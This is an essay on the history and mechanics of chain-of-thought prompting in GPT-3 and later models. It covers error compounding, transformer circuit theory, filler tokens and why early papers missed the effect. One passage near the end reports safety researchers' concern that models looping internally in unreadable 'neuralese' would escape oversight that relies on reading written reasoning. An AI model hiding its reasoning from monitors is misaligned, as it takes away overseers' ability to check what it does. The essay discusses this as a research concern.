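The nested example above has four operations, and each one after the first needs the result of the one before. To answer directly, GPT-3 has to do all four in a single pass. Information moves through the layers in only one direction, so an earlier layer can't use a result from a later one.

Once GPT-3 has written "3" in place of "5 − 2", the 3 is part of the text, and the next pass starts from the first layer with that result already available. Gwern describes this in *NN Inner Monologue* as reusing the output as a working memory. GPT-3 needs one because it has no recurrent state, so it can't carry an internal result from the end of one pass to the beginning of the next.

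Ekin Akyürek and Afra Feyza Akyürek of MIT CSAIL found good evidence for this account in June 2022, when they tested variations of a prompt for adding long numbers. Their template worked through the sum column by column and recorded which digit to write and which to carry. When they removed those records but kept the column-by-column steps, accuracy dropped. Labelling the carried digit also helped, because the model otherwise had to work out which number in a sum such as 1 + 8 + 9 was the carry.

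They also changed the opening line from "I am a perfect calculator" to "I am a robot", which made little or no difference. This is modest evidence, from a later model, that AI Dungeon's characters helped more by writing out their working than by being clever.

### How errors multiply

Errors compound over the steps of a written solution as they did over the eight replies in Robertson's run. If GPT-3 gets each of n steps right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole solution is right with probability p^n. With five steps, the final answer is right 59% of the time if each step is 90% reliable, and 95% of the time if each is 99% reliable. Gwern uses these figures to explain why written steps can help so much. Writing out the steps makes each part of the task easier, and a small gain in reliability on each part becomes a large gain in the final answer. He guesses that getting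 the same improvement without written steps might take a model of more than ten times the scale.

A direct answer requires the same operations, but the model does them less reliably when it has to fit them into one pass. Depth 1 in EleutherAI's test involved about two operations. GPT-3 scored 66% with steps and 15% when answering directly, which are the scores that success rates of 81% and 39% per operation, respectively, would produce.

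The same arithmetic explains why steps did little for small models. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will get a five-step solution right only 17% of the time. The EleutherAI experimenter who commented on nost's essay reported that larger models were dramatically better at solving problems in several steps, while their accuracy in a single step rose more gradually.

GPT-3's accuracy fell faster with depth than it would have if each level had the same independent 66% chance of success. Accuracy would then have been 0.66, 0.44 and 0.29, but the measured figures were 0.66, 0.39 and 0.17. This happened because the steps at greater depth were harder. A deeper expression has more brackets and more text to copy, and repeated multiplication produces larger numbers. EleutherAI also suggested that ten examples might not have been enough to make the format clear.

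Malformed responses could account for nearly all of the extra fall. If none of them ended in the right number, GPT-3 got 69%, 53% and 32% of the well-formed ones right. Independent errors starting from 69% would give 48% and 34% instead of 53% and 32%. Assuming that every malformed response ended in a wrong number is probably too simple, because a response that skipped a step counted as malformed but could still have reached the right one.

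EleutherAI also reported the share of wrong steps in well-formed responses, which rose from 34% to 59% and then 80%. These figures are so close to the overall shares of wrong answers (34%, 61% and 83%) that they may be the percentage of these responses that contain a mistake. If so, accuracy fell faster than independent errors would predict even in well-formed responses, and the arithmetic itself was getting less reliable.

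### How GPT-3 reads numbers

A separate problem is that GPT-3 doesn't process numbers digit by digit. Its tokens come from byte-pair encoding, which gives common strings of characters their own token. In an invented example, it might receive 1847 as "18" and "47" but 1848 as "184" and "8", so the 8 in the hundreds column is at the end of a token in the first number and in the middle of one in the second. Column-by-column addition is hard to learn when the same column can fall at different places in a token.

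The way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens cannot explain the gap between the direct and step-by-step scores, because it was the same for both, and EleutherAI drew both sets of problems from the same kind of expression. Tokenization could still have caused some of the errors on deeper expressions, where the numbers were larger.

Addition tests at MIT CSAIL show that the way numbers are split into tokens can affect whether written steps help. With numbers in their usual form, code-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 trained on code, did better with plain questions and answers than with the column-by-column template. When the researchers put a comma between every pair of digits, plain questions and answers failed and the template did much better, but it still scored lower than plain questions and answers had on ordinary numbers.

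The likely reason is that the model had already learned to add ordinary numbers in one pass. A procedure for single digits doesn't suit tokens of two or three digits, so it didn't help there. Once the commas made the one-pass method useless, the written procedure helped. The researchers used only 100 pairs of numbers for each length and three examples in most prompts, and they cautioned readers about some of the comparisons. Adding "Let's think step-by-step" to a prompt with no examples did not work on their additions.

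### What the padded prompt rules out

Worked solutions are longer than direct answers, so GPT-3 runs many more times before it reaches the final number. EleutherAI added the spaces to find out whether this extra running time alone would help, but GPT-3 did slightly worse with the spaces than without them at every depth.

EleutherAI calls the scores with blank-space padding consistently and significantly worse. If each score came from 2,000 problems, only the difference at depth 2 is too large to be explained by chance. The safe conclusion is that the padding did not improve GPT-3's scores.

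A space gives GPT-3 another position at which to compute, but it can't carry a result back to the first layer as a written "3" can, because it is the same token whatever the model has computed so far. This fits the working-memory account. The test doesn't show whether a model could learn to use blank space in some other way, since ordinary text would not have trained GPT-3 to do so.

The padded prompt doesn't rule out the possibility that the worked examples helped only by showing GPT-3 the method, but Wei and colleagues' test with the reasoning placed after the answer counts against this. They also had a model write dots in place of the reasoning, which worked no better than EleutherAI's spaces.

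### What transformers can compute in theory

GPT-3 is a transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. Since 2023, theorists have proved results about what transformers can compute with and without intermediate tokens. They do this by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The depth of a circuit is its longest chain of gates from input to output, so it limits how many operations can each depend on the one before.

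A transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is, using gates for "and", "or", "not" and majority vote. Such circuits can do a great deal of work side by side but only a fixed amount in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how far intermediate tokens extend this:

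| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more; it still can't tell in general whether a route of one-way links connects two points in a network |
| About n | Everything that a finite-state machine can compute |
| About n² | Enough to solve the route problem |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a time that is a fixed power of n |

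A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. The procedure that users gave GPT-3 for parity is a finite-state machine with two states, "odd" and "even". It produces one token for each digit, so it belongs in the "about n" row of the table.

Li, Liu and colleagues proved a similar result with a simple construction in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). A transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing the output of one gate at a time. Later steps can read each output as an input, so the chain of gates can be as long as the text.

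They also explain why a handful of steps adds little. Ten tokens that are each 0 or 1 can form only 1,024 sequences, and a wide circuit can check all of them at once and keep the consistent one. A long solution has too many possible sequences to check this way.

Li and colleagues proved a stricter limit for transformers that store every number with a fixed number of bits. Without written steps, such a transformer can't determine the parity of arbitrarily long strings, but it can if it writes about one token per digit. This limit depends on the assumption about bits, so it doesn't establish that GPT-3 had to fail at parity. If the number of bits can grow slowly with the length of the input, a transformer can compute parity without written steps, and in practice a transformer with a single layer can learn it for strings of moderate length.

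### Training small transformers with and without steps

Li and colleagues also tested the theory by training small transformers from scratch. One task was to follow a series of rearrangements of five objects, like tracking a ball in a shell game with five cups. Theorists believe this can't be done in a fixed number of parallel stages. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five positions. Transformers that wrote down the arrangement after every move solved the task, even with very few layers.

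The experiment included a control that EleutherAI's lacked. Some of the transformers learned to predict the same intermediate arrangements but could not read them back as text. They had as much information about the method as the others, but did much worse on tasks that must be done in sequence. They did well, up to a reasonable length, on adding numbers modulo 7, which can be done in parallel. So for these small models at least, the benefit of written steps cannot come only from information about how to solve the problem.

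Feng and colleagues asked a similar question about mathematics in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023). According to Merrill and Sabharwal, they found that written steps let a transformer solve a modular arithmetic problem that it probably can't solve directly. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock.

### How far the theorems apply to GPT-3

The results about what transformers can't do mostly rest on unproved assumptions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an August 2026 survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, notes that nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems in the last row of the table. Most theorists believe it is. The results about what transformers can do with steps don't need this assumption, but they use simplified versions of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different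 parts of the text.

A bigger gap is that the theorems describe what a transformer could compute with the best possible parameters, but don't show that training will find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link to trained models a central challenge for the field.

The limits also concern inputs that grow while the number of layers stays fixed. EleutherAI's expressions were short, and the theorems don't rule out 96 layers doing four small operations in a row. The theorems explain why some problem must eventually be too long for a direct answer and why steps remove that limit, but not why GPT-3 had already reached its limit at two or three operations. That depended on what it had learned, and later models have learned to do much more in one pass.

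### Filler tokens and direct answers since GPT-3

Researchers now use the term "filler tokens" for text that, like EleutherAI's spaces, contains no information about the problem. For several years, they found much the same result as EleutherAI. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, Sachan had models write something like "a b c d e" before solving a problem and found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

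Pfau, Merrill and Bowman cautioned in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that this might not hold for larger models. They had trained small transformers to use filler, although doing so required special training on problems the models could split into parallel parts.

Larger models later benefited from filler without such training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, credit Ryan Greenblatt with finding this in commercial models, and report it in two models whose parameters are public. One of them, DeepSeek V3, solved 31% of small systems of equations when it answered immediately and 61% with filler between the question and the answer. On questions such as "What is Mozart's age at death plus 93?", its score rose from 54% to 72%. Filler before the question did not help, presumably because the model had not yet read the problem it had to solve.

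Brauer and colleagues then looked inside the models. When a question asked for the sum of two facts, one fact appeared at the early filler positions and the other at later ones, and the sum formed in the last layers just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, both facts were usually present but the sum was missing. A similar failure to combine the parts is also a plausible explanation for GPT-3's trouble with OpenAI's composite problems.

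On the equations, the computation looked more like a single pass spread over many positions than like a written solution. The theory would suggest this, because filler lets a model do more work in parallel but gives it no way to send a result from a late layer back to the first.

Some models no longer need any help with problems like EleutherAI's. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models nested expressions with five to seven operations on numbers between −99 and 99. The models had to answer immediately, after ten solved examples, with or without a count from 1 to 100 as filler. Five of the results show the range:

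| Model | Direct (% correct) | With filler (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 |

GPT-3 had scored 1.6% on shorter expressions with smaller numbers. GPT-5.5's score calls for some caution because the researchers could not force it to begin with the answer. They discarded any response that included written reasoning, which can leave mostly the easier problems. Discarding badly affected the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote reasoning in about 90% of its responses when asked to produce the filler. But GPT-5.5's margin of error is about what it would be if nearly all 1,000 problems had counted, so discarding probably changed its score very little. The researchers also had to rely on a setting from the company that ran the models to switch off hidden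 reasoning.

Baherwani and colleagues write that leading models still could not multiply five-digit numbers without written steps, so the researchers tested multiplication with four-digit numbers.

Their results also suggest another reason EleutherAI's spaces may have done slight harm. With some fillers, such as a list of animals, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-397B on multiplication fell from about 91% to almost zero, because it stopped giving short answers and wrote at length. Odd text before the answer can disrupt the format as well as give the model room to calculate. Not all of the benefit of filler comes from extra calculation, however. In one test, Qwen3-235B improved by about the same amount even when the researchers stopped the filler positions from reading the question.

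### Models that loop internally

Recurrent depth, which OpenAI reportedly used in Astra, lets a model do more work in sequence without writing anything, by sending its internal result back through its layers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains how this differs from written steps. A model that writes steps has to turn its result into words and read them again, while a looping model passes on a list of thousands of numbers that people can't yet read. People who want to stress that these numbers are unreadable call them "neuralese".

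From July 2020, AI Dungeon players used prompts to get GPT-3 to work through hard questions in a written scratchpad. The essay dates this practice to 2024 and describes earlier models as stuck, which is about right only for models that AI companies trained to reason this way.

The Information first reported on Astra at the start of September 2026. Raschka, a machine learning researcher, called the accounts of the model's architecture rumours, and the model reportedly made limited use of looping. A few extra loops act like a few extra layers, so the limits on direct answers would still apply in principle. Those limits would disappear only if the number of loops could grow with the length of the problem, as the number of written steps can.

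Safety researchers were alarmed because they rely on reading a model's written steps to check what it is doing. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) reports that Greenblatt said the news, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". According to Slashdot, he mainly fears that companies will extend the technique until models do almost all their reasoning internally. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the company is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable.

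## Why published evaluations missed the effect

Researchers had published work on having models write out their steps since 2017, and several groups were experimenting with the idea while AI Dungeon players were posting their screenshots. But most of these researchers trained models to write steps or used models much smaller than GPT-3. Until late 2021, research papers hardly ever made the comparison needed to check the hobbyists' results, which was to have a very large model answer the same questions with and without written steps, with no further training.

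### Research on written steps, 2017 to 2021

Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with written explanations, which they called rationales. They trained a small neural network, of a type older than the transformer, to write the rationale before choosing an answer. The network used built-in operations, such as division and square roots, for calculations. It got 36.4% of 250 test problems right, while guessing among the five options would get 20%.

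Three ordinary networks trained on the same rationales, but without the built-in operations, scored between 20.2% and 20.8%. Explanations apparently did little for a model that couldn't do the arithmetic in them. Even the best model solved mostly problems that needed only one or two operations, such as finding how many cakes make 120 slices if each cake gives 10.

Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, prompted existing models without training them further. Their paper came out in April 2020, a month before OpenAI described GPT-3, so they used GPT-2 and similar models. One of their examples asks whether Brett or Ian took longer to find a job. The researchers supplied the start of a question, such as "What is the purpose of", and the model completed it, for instance by asking about an internship, and then answered it. A program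 added each of these answers to the original text in turn and picked the option that the model then rated most probable.

Having a model write down background facts improved scores on four of six sets of common-sense questions. With the largest GPT-2 choosing the answers, accuracy on questions about everyday physical tasks rose from 63.4% to 69.5%. On CommonsenseQA, the test that one of blixt's readers later proposed, accuracy fell from 34.0% to 26.9%. Human judges found many of the additions that helped to be irrelevant or false. The method is closer to Brockman's synonyms than to the AI Dungeon players' arithmetic, because the model wrote down facts rather than working through a calculation.

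The nearest academic match to what the hobbyists did was *Thinking Aloud* (Betz, Richardson and Voigt, March 2021), which had GPT-2 write about logic puzzles before answering them, without further training. A puzzle might state that Jill is green, that green people are loud and that loud people are guilty, with some irrelevant rules mixed in. One version of the prompt ended with "Explain!", while others began with two worked examples.

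Writing an explanation first raised GPT-2's accuracy by up to 9 percentage points on puzzles where it had been doing worse than chance, but lowered accuracy where it had already been doing well. Betz and colleagues found that GPT-2 chose whichever answer the rules mentioned most often, and still did so after writing its explanation. "The reasoning is all in the context generation, the final prediction remains 'stupid'," they wrote. The explanation helped by mentioning the right answer more often.

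*Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration* (Recchia, 2021) instead used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a task. Recchia trained the smallest version of GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, to find the remainder in a long division. He wrote a program that produced 200 worked divisions, laid out on a grid like squared paper. The examples recorded each symbol written on the grid, each square looked at, and comments such as which of two digits was larger.

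After this training, GPT-Neo got 81.8% of the test problems right. A copy trained on 200 problems with only their answers got 1.8%. The details of the steps mattered too, since a copy that learned to write the symbols without the looking or the comments scored 1.0%. A separate program corrected the best version whenever it misreported a symbol it had written earlier. Still, other researchers had trained a transformer on two million such problems without steps, and it had scored below 40%.

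Finally, at the end of November 2021, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, tested written steps on models with up to 137 billion parameters, close to the size of GPT-3. Most of the authors worked at Google. They called the space for the steps a "scratchpad". To evaluate −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, for example, the model would write −7, 7 and 5 on separate lines and then give the total, 5. They fine-tuned models to do this, but they also tried prompting alone, with three or four worked examples:

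| Task | Prompted, direct (% correct) | Prompted, with steps (% correct) | Fine-tuned, direct (% correct) | Fine-tuned, with steps (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating polynomials | 8.8 | 20.1 | 31.8 | 50.7 |
| Predicting the output of short programs | 11 | 26.5 | 20 | 41.5 |

The prompted scores show the same effect the hobbyists had found, measured on a very large model more than sixteen months after kleptid's posts. The paper's abstract describes the finding as surprising.

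Nye and colleagues also checked whether the training examples had helped only because they contained more information. They took models that had learned addition with a scratchpad and retrained them to answer directly. These models did no better than ones that had never used a scratchpad, so the benefit depended on writing out the steps during the test.

### Why written steps lowered scores on MATH

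In one prominent paper, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) found that written steps hurt performance. They collected 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, each with a full solution. They trained GPT-2 on millions of simpler exercises and then on 7,500 of the competition problems. Half of this final round trained the model to give the answer directly, and the other half trained it to write out the full solution. Ending the prompt with "Final Answer:" or "Full Solution:" then selected which one the model produced.

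The researchers tested the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on the remaining 5,000 problems:

| How GPT-2 was trained | How it answered | % correct |
|---|---|---|
| On answers and full solutions | Directly | 6.9 |
| On answers and full solutions | After writing its own solution | 5.3 |
| On answers only | Directly | 6.3 |

The model answered about 80 fewer of the 5,000 problems correctly when it wrote a solution first, which is too large a drop to put down to chance. The two direct scores differ by only about 30 problems, which could easily be chance, although the paper treats the difference as a benefit of training on solutions.

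Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that errors snowball, with an early mistake throwing off everything the model writes afterwards. Compounding errors also limited Robertson and EleutherAI. The effect was probably severe here, because the problems were hard enough that a computer science PhD student who disliked mathematics got only 8 out of 20.

Snowballing can't be the whole explanation, because a smaller GPT-2 made poor use of even correct steps. When the researchers gave it the correct solution with only the final answer missing, it got only about 40% right, even though the answer often followed directly from the last line.

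Direct answers may also have been partly guesses. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-2 writes several lines of invalid algebra and still arrives at the correct answer, 8. A model that gets 7% of problems right by picking likely-looking numbers gains nothing from writing invalid steps first, and those steps may lead it away from a lucky guess.

The hobbyists had given much easier problems to a model more than a hundred times larger, so the two results do not conflict. But a reader of the MATH paper could easily have thought they did, because its introduction says that having "models" write solutions decreased accuracy. The experiment it describes used only the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2.

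The researchers tested the full GPT-3, but in a way that could not have revealed the effect. Their prompt contained eight example problems with final answers but no worked solutions, which they left out "due to space". Two or three worked examples would probably have fitted, but the paper does not report trying this. They also limited GPT-3's output to 20 tokens, which would have cut off any working after a line or so. It scored 5.2%.

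It is hard to know what GPT-3 would have scored if it had written out steps, because competition problems may have been too difficult for it anyway. The MATH paper said that written solutions might raise accuracy once models became more reliable. It gave much less reason to expect gains from larger models, estimating that reaching 40% on MATH would take about 10³⁵ parameters if the trend continued. *MathNet* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 69.3% of a set of Olympiad-level problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.4%. The estimate assumed that models would keep answering in the same way, but newer models write long solutions, and their training has changed in many other ways.

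### The two sentences about steps in the GSM8K paper

OpenAI's own researchers reported a large effect in October 2021, but only in passing. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps to solve. The paper was mainly about the verifier, a second model that picks the most promising of 100 attempted solutions to a problem.

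"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (2021) notes at the end of its section on fine-tuning that the model needed to write its full solution before the answer. When a model with 6 billion parameters was fine-tuned to give the answer directly, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The paper covers this in two sentences and doesn't mention it again.

Some of the 15-point difference may come from better arithmetic. Because the models often got sums wrong, the researchers had added annotations to the training solutions that let a model use a calculator. These annotations appear inside the written working, so a model that gave only the final number presumably had no calculator. Better arithmetic probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the problems also required working out which numbers to combine and in what order.

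The problems in Cobbe and colleagues' dataset were much closer to the hobbyists' than those in MATH were. They were about cookies, milk and books, and needed only basic arithmetic. The data were also cleaner than some earlier collections. Cobbe and colleagues mention that about 30% of MathQA, which is derived from the 2017 algebra problems, contained inconsistencies. That supports EleutherAI's suspicion that messy data had hidden any benefit from written steps there.

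These researchers had unrestricted access to the full GPT-3. They fine-tuned it and prompted it with examples to draft questions for the people writing the dataset. But their paper includes no results from showing it a few worked solutions and asking it to solve a new problem. They estimated that a fine-tuned model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems without a verifier.

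### Prompts and scoring rules that left no room for steps

The format of the tests is the best supported of the proposed causes of the delay. The GPT-3 paper's arithmetic prompts put every answer straight after the question. The MATH paper did the same with GPT-3 and also limited the model's output. Shwartz and colleagues describe another common way to test a model without training it, which was to have it assign a probability to each answer choice, so that it wrote nothing.

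OpenAI's researchers tried several phrasings of the prompt when they tested GPT-3 on Word in Context, a benchmark (a standard set of problems for comparing models). People sometimes say evaluations missed the effect because they used a single fixed prompt for each benchmark, which is slightly inaccurate for GPT-3. But the researchers' prompts all asked for the answer immediately, so trying more phrasings like these might not have helped.

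Scoring only the final answer still allows a model to write out steps. The programs for MATH and GSM8K, for example, ignored the working and checked the last number. But this kind of scoring can hide the benefit of the steps. When Nye and colleagues prompted their largest model to trace short programs step by step, it scored roughly zero. They found that it kept using the variable name "v0" in the last line, where the scoring program required "output". After they changed the rule to accept "v0", the score was 26.5%, compared with 11% for direct answers.

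A team that looked only at the first score would have concluded that prompting for steps made the model useless. The record does not show whether this happened to anyone else, because researchers seldom publish prompts that seem to fail.

### Training instead of prompting

Researchers were also in the habit of training models for each task, which Shwartz and colleagues called "the standard practice" in 2020. Ling, Recchia and Cobbe all trained their models to write steps, and so did Nye and Hendrycks in most of their experiments. The habit was sensible because models trained for a task usually scored higher. On Word in Context, the best of them were more than 25 points ahead of GPT-3.

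If a model writes good steps after training on thousands of worked solutions, the natural conclusion is that it learned to do so from them. The hobbyists hadn't trained GPT-3, so their successes had to come from something it could already do. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the scratchpad as an idea that Nye and colleagues proposed "through supervised training", and doesn't mention in that passage that it also worked with a prompt.

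Training on too few examples can even make steps look harmful. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on 374 programming problems to predict the output of programs written by people. It solved 10.3% of the test tasks directly and 5.1% with steps. When they added about 17,000 programs the model had generated to the training data, the score with steps rose to 17.3% and the direct score fell to 5.1%. The first experiment alone would have been a second negative result, like the one on MATH.

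### Small models and restricted access

Researchers took longer to find the effect partly because they tested small models. The MATH result and the mixed results on logic puzzles both came from models with 1.5 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues later found that prompting for steps helped only at around 100 billion parameters or more, which suggests that most researchers were testing models in which the effect was weak or absent.

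But a small model can make good use of steps if it has learned a fixed procedure, as Recchia showed with a model one-twelfth the size of the largest GPT-2. Size matters most when the model has to work out which steps to take. The GSM8K result falls between these two cases, because a 6-billion-parameter model benefited a good deal after training on varied problems.

Researchers had practical reasons for choosing small models. Cobbe and colleagues worked at OpenAI, which owned GPT-3, but they still called their 6-billion-parameter model "significantly more convenient for research purposes" than the full GPT-3. People outside OpenAI had fewer options. When Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI's service let users fine-tune models only up to 13 billion parameters, and it could not run their extra training on millions of exercises.

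Restricted access therefore limited what outsiders could train, but it is a weaker explanation for why nobody tried a better prompt. The MATH researchers could already send prompts to the full GPT-3, OpenAI's staff had no restrictions, and Google had a model of similar size. AI Dungeon players had worse access than any of them. It is plausible, though conjecture, that wider access could still have led to an earlier discovery, because more researchers would have been experimenting with the model and one of them could have found the effect by chance.

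### Fair comparisons between models

Another proposed cause is that researchers avoided searching for better prompts because they wanted to compare models fairly. If one model gets a prompt that somebody spent a week improving and another gets a first draft, a difference in their scores is weak evidence about the models. The easiest solution is to give every model the same plain prompt.

None of these papers gives this explanation for leaving out steps. The MATH paper cited a lack of space. OpenAI also tried to find a better phrasing for Word in Context, which shows that researchers did not regard searching as improper. The explanation may be right about the field in general, but the record doesn't establish it.

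A plain prompt does not guarantee a fair comparison between models. In *GPT is becoming a Turing machine*, Jojic, Wang and Jojic (2023) raised a later GPT-3 model's accuracy on logic puzzles from 32% to 76% with a long prompt that laid out a procedure to follow. They asked whether a model might lose a comparison only because nobody has found the right prompt for it.

Some researchers understood this problem before 2022. Betz and colleagues noted, citing earlier work, that a fixed set of hand-written questions measures only a lower bound on what a model can do. Gwern made a very similar argument about failed prompts. But no one could tell from this principle which prompt to try next.

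### Findings that researchers did not cite

The hobbyists posted on 4chan, Twitter, Hacker News and LessWrong, and the research papers did not cite them. *Show Your Work* cites none of their posts, nor the paper that Reynolds and McDonell had based on this kind of experimentation.

The same list omits all the other papers on written steps described here, from the algebra rationales of 2017 to the GSM8K paper, published only a month earlier. All of these were available where researchers usually look for papers. Publishing on a forum may have made the hobbyists' work harder to notice, but publishing a formal paper evidently didn't guarantee notice either. The work was scattered across several research topics, including common-sense questions, logic puzzles, mathematics and predicting what programs do, each with its own literature.

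A missing citation also does not prove that nobody had read the posts. Cobbe and colleagues hoped that their written solutions would shed light on language models' "internal monologues", a term blixt had used on Hacker News a year before. They may have picked it up from the hobbyists or just chosen an ordinary phrase for talking to oneself.

Most of the posts gave no success rates, so even a researcher who had read every post would have found most of them hard to use. The main exception from 2020 was Brockman's result on Word in Context. It is also the best evidence that where a result was published mattered, since even specialists in that test apparently missed the result for nearly two years.

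## From a hobbyists' paper to the papers of 2022, and who gets the credit

One research paper, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021), did cite the hobbyists. It appeared in February 2021, seven months after kleptid's posts, and credited kleptid and Robertson with using dialogue to make GPT-3 break mathematics problems into steps. Reynolds and McDonell wrote that people had shared most successful prompting techniques on blogs and social media, and that these contributions were too scattered to list in full. At least one of the two researchers had spent several weeks playing AI Dungeon.

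They turned the hobbyists' practice into general advice but did not measure how much written steps improved accuracy. Most of those measurements came in 2022, from researchers who did not cite the posts.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Almost a year before the first chain-of-thought paper, Reynolds and McDonell started from the limit that Gwern had described. They compared demanding an immediate answer from GPT-3 to taking away a person's scratch paper during a test. GPT-3 had barely beaten guessing on some sections of a large multiple-choice test, and they suspected that the test's format was part of the reason.

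They advised having GPT-3 reason before answering. A model that has already written an answer tends to justify it, so reasoning afterwards is unlikely to improve the answer. For multiple-choice questions, they suggested the opening "Let's consider each of these answer choices".

kleptid and Robertson had guided GPT-3 by hand, which is impractical for a test with thousands of questions. Reynolds and McDonell thought that GPT-3 already knew general ways of working through problems and often needed only an opening that called for one. They named such an opening a "metaprompt". It could be as short as "This problem asks us to". Another, which later researchers tested, was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps."

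A program also has to find the answer in the model's reasoning, whose length isn't known in advance. Reynolds and McDonell had GPT-3 calculate, after each new token, how likely the words "Thus, the correct answer is" were to come next. When that probability peaked, they inserted the words themselves and let GPT-3 finish the sentence.

Their worked example for the splitting phrase defines f(x) as x times x and asks for f(f(3)). GPT-3 rewrote this as f(3*3) and then as 3*3*3, or 27. It next noted correctly that f(3) is 9, but repeated the answer 27. The right answer is 81, because f(9) is 9 times 9.

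Reynolds and McDonell printed the solution believing it was correct, and a reader pointed out the error months later. The example illustrates their own warning about giving a verdict too early, because GPT-3 wrote 27 before it reached the 9 it needed in its second line.

They also tried the phrase on an analogy question from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, that asked for a pair of words related in the same way as "braggart" and "modesty". GPT-3 wrote a sensible four-step plan, and the paper prints only that plan. When GPT-3 carried it out, it chose "invalid" and "malady" instead of "fledgling" and "experience".

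The two examples show that a general opening could make GPT-3 write out steps for two very different kinds of question, with no solved examples and nobody guiding it. Neither is evidence that the phrase made GPT-3 more accurate.

### The translation test

Reynolds and McDonell measured only how well GPT-3 translated French into English with different prompts. They wanted to show that solved examples mainly specify the task and do little to teach the model how to do it. If so, a clear prompt with no examples should work about as well as one with examples.

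Their simplest prompt put "French:" before the French sentence and "English:" on the next line. They tested it against the GPT-3 paper's format on Babbage and Curie, two smaller versions of GPT-3. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
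| Colon format, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Colon format, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Colon format, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |

The colon prompt with no examples scored more than five points higher than ten examples in OpenAI's format on Curie, but 1.6 points lower on Babbage. Adding ten examples to the colon prompt barely improved its score on either model, which is good evidence that GPT-3 could already translate.

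The result is easy to overstate. With 64 examples, OpenAI had reported scores of 36.4 and 38.3, higher than any in the table, for what Reynolds and McDonell took to be the same two models. OpenAI's online service would not let them send that many examples, so they used ten. They also tested only one pair of languages, because they were short of time and money.

With OpenAI's prompt and no examples, GPT-3 often wrote another French sentence or a row of blanks instead of attempting a translation. A low score could therefore mean that GPT-3 had not recognised the task. Adding a single example in the colon format made the results worse, because GPT-3 treated the example and the sentence to be translated as parts of the same story.

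Translation needs no written steps, so this test isn't direct evidence about them. But it made it plausible that a short phrase could be enough to get GPT-3 to reason in steps, if examples mostly point the model to something it can already do. Nobody published a proper test of that until May 2022.

### What Wei and colleagues measured

In January 2022, Wei and colleagues first tested prompts that put eight solved word problems before each new one, either with the reasoning or with only the answers.

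The first version of their paper covered six sets of school mathematics problems and five models from Google's LaMDA family, with between 422 million and 137 billion parameters. They ran every test five times with the examples in a different order and averaged the scores. Reasoning helped the largest model most on MultiArith, whose problems take several steps, and on OpenAI's GSM8K:

| What came with the examples | MultiArith (% correct) | GSM8K (% correct) |
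|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 45.0 | 14.8 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Dots, then answer | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 7.6 | 5.9 |

Accuracy on MultiArith rose almost sixfold. On GSM8K it more than doubled, but the model still got about 85% of the problems wrong. The original GPT-3, which the hobbyists had used, improved by a similar amount.

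The last three rows show tests of other explanations for the gain. The bottom row supports Reynolds and McDonell's warning about reasoning that follows the answer.

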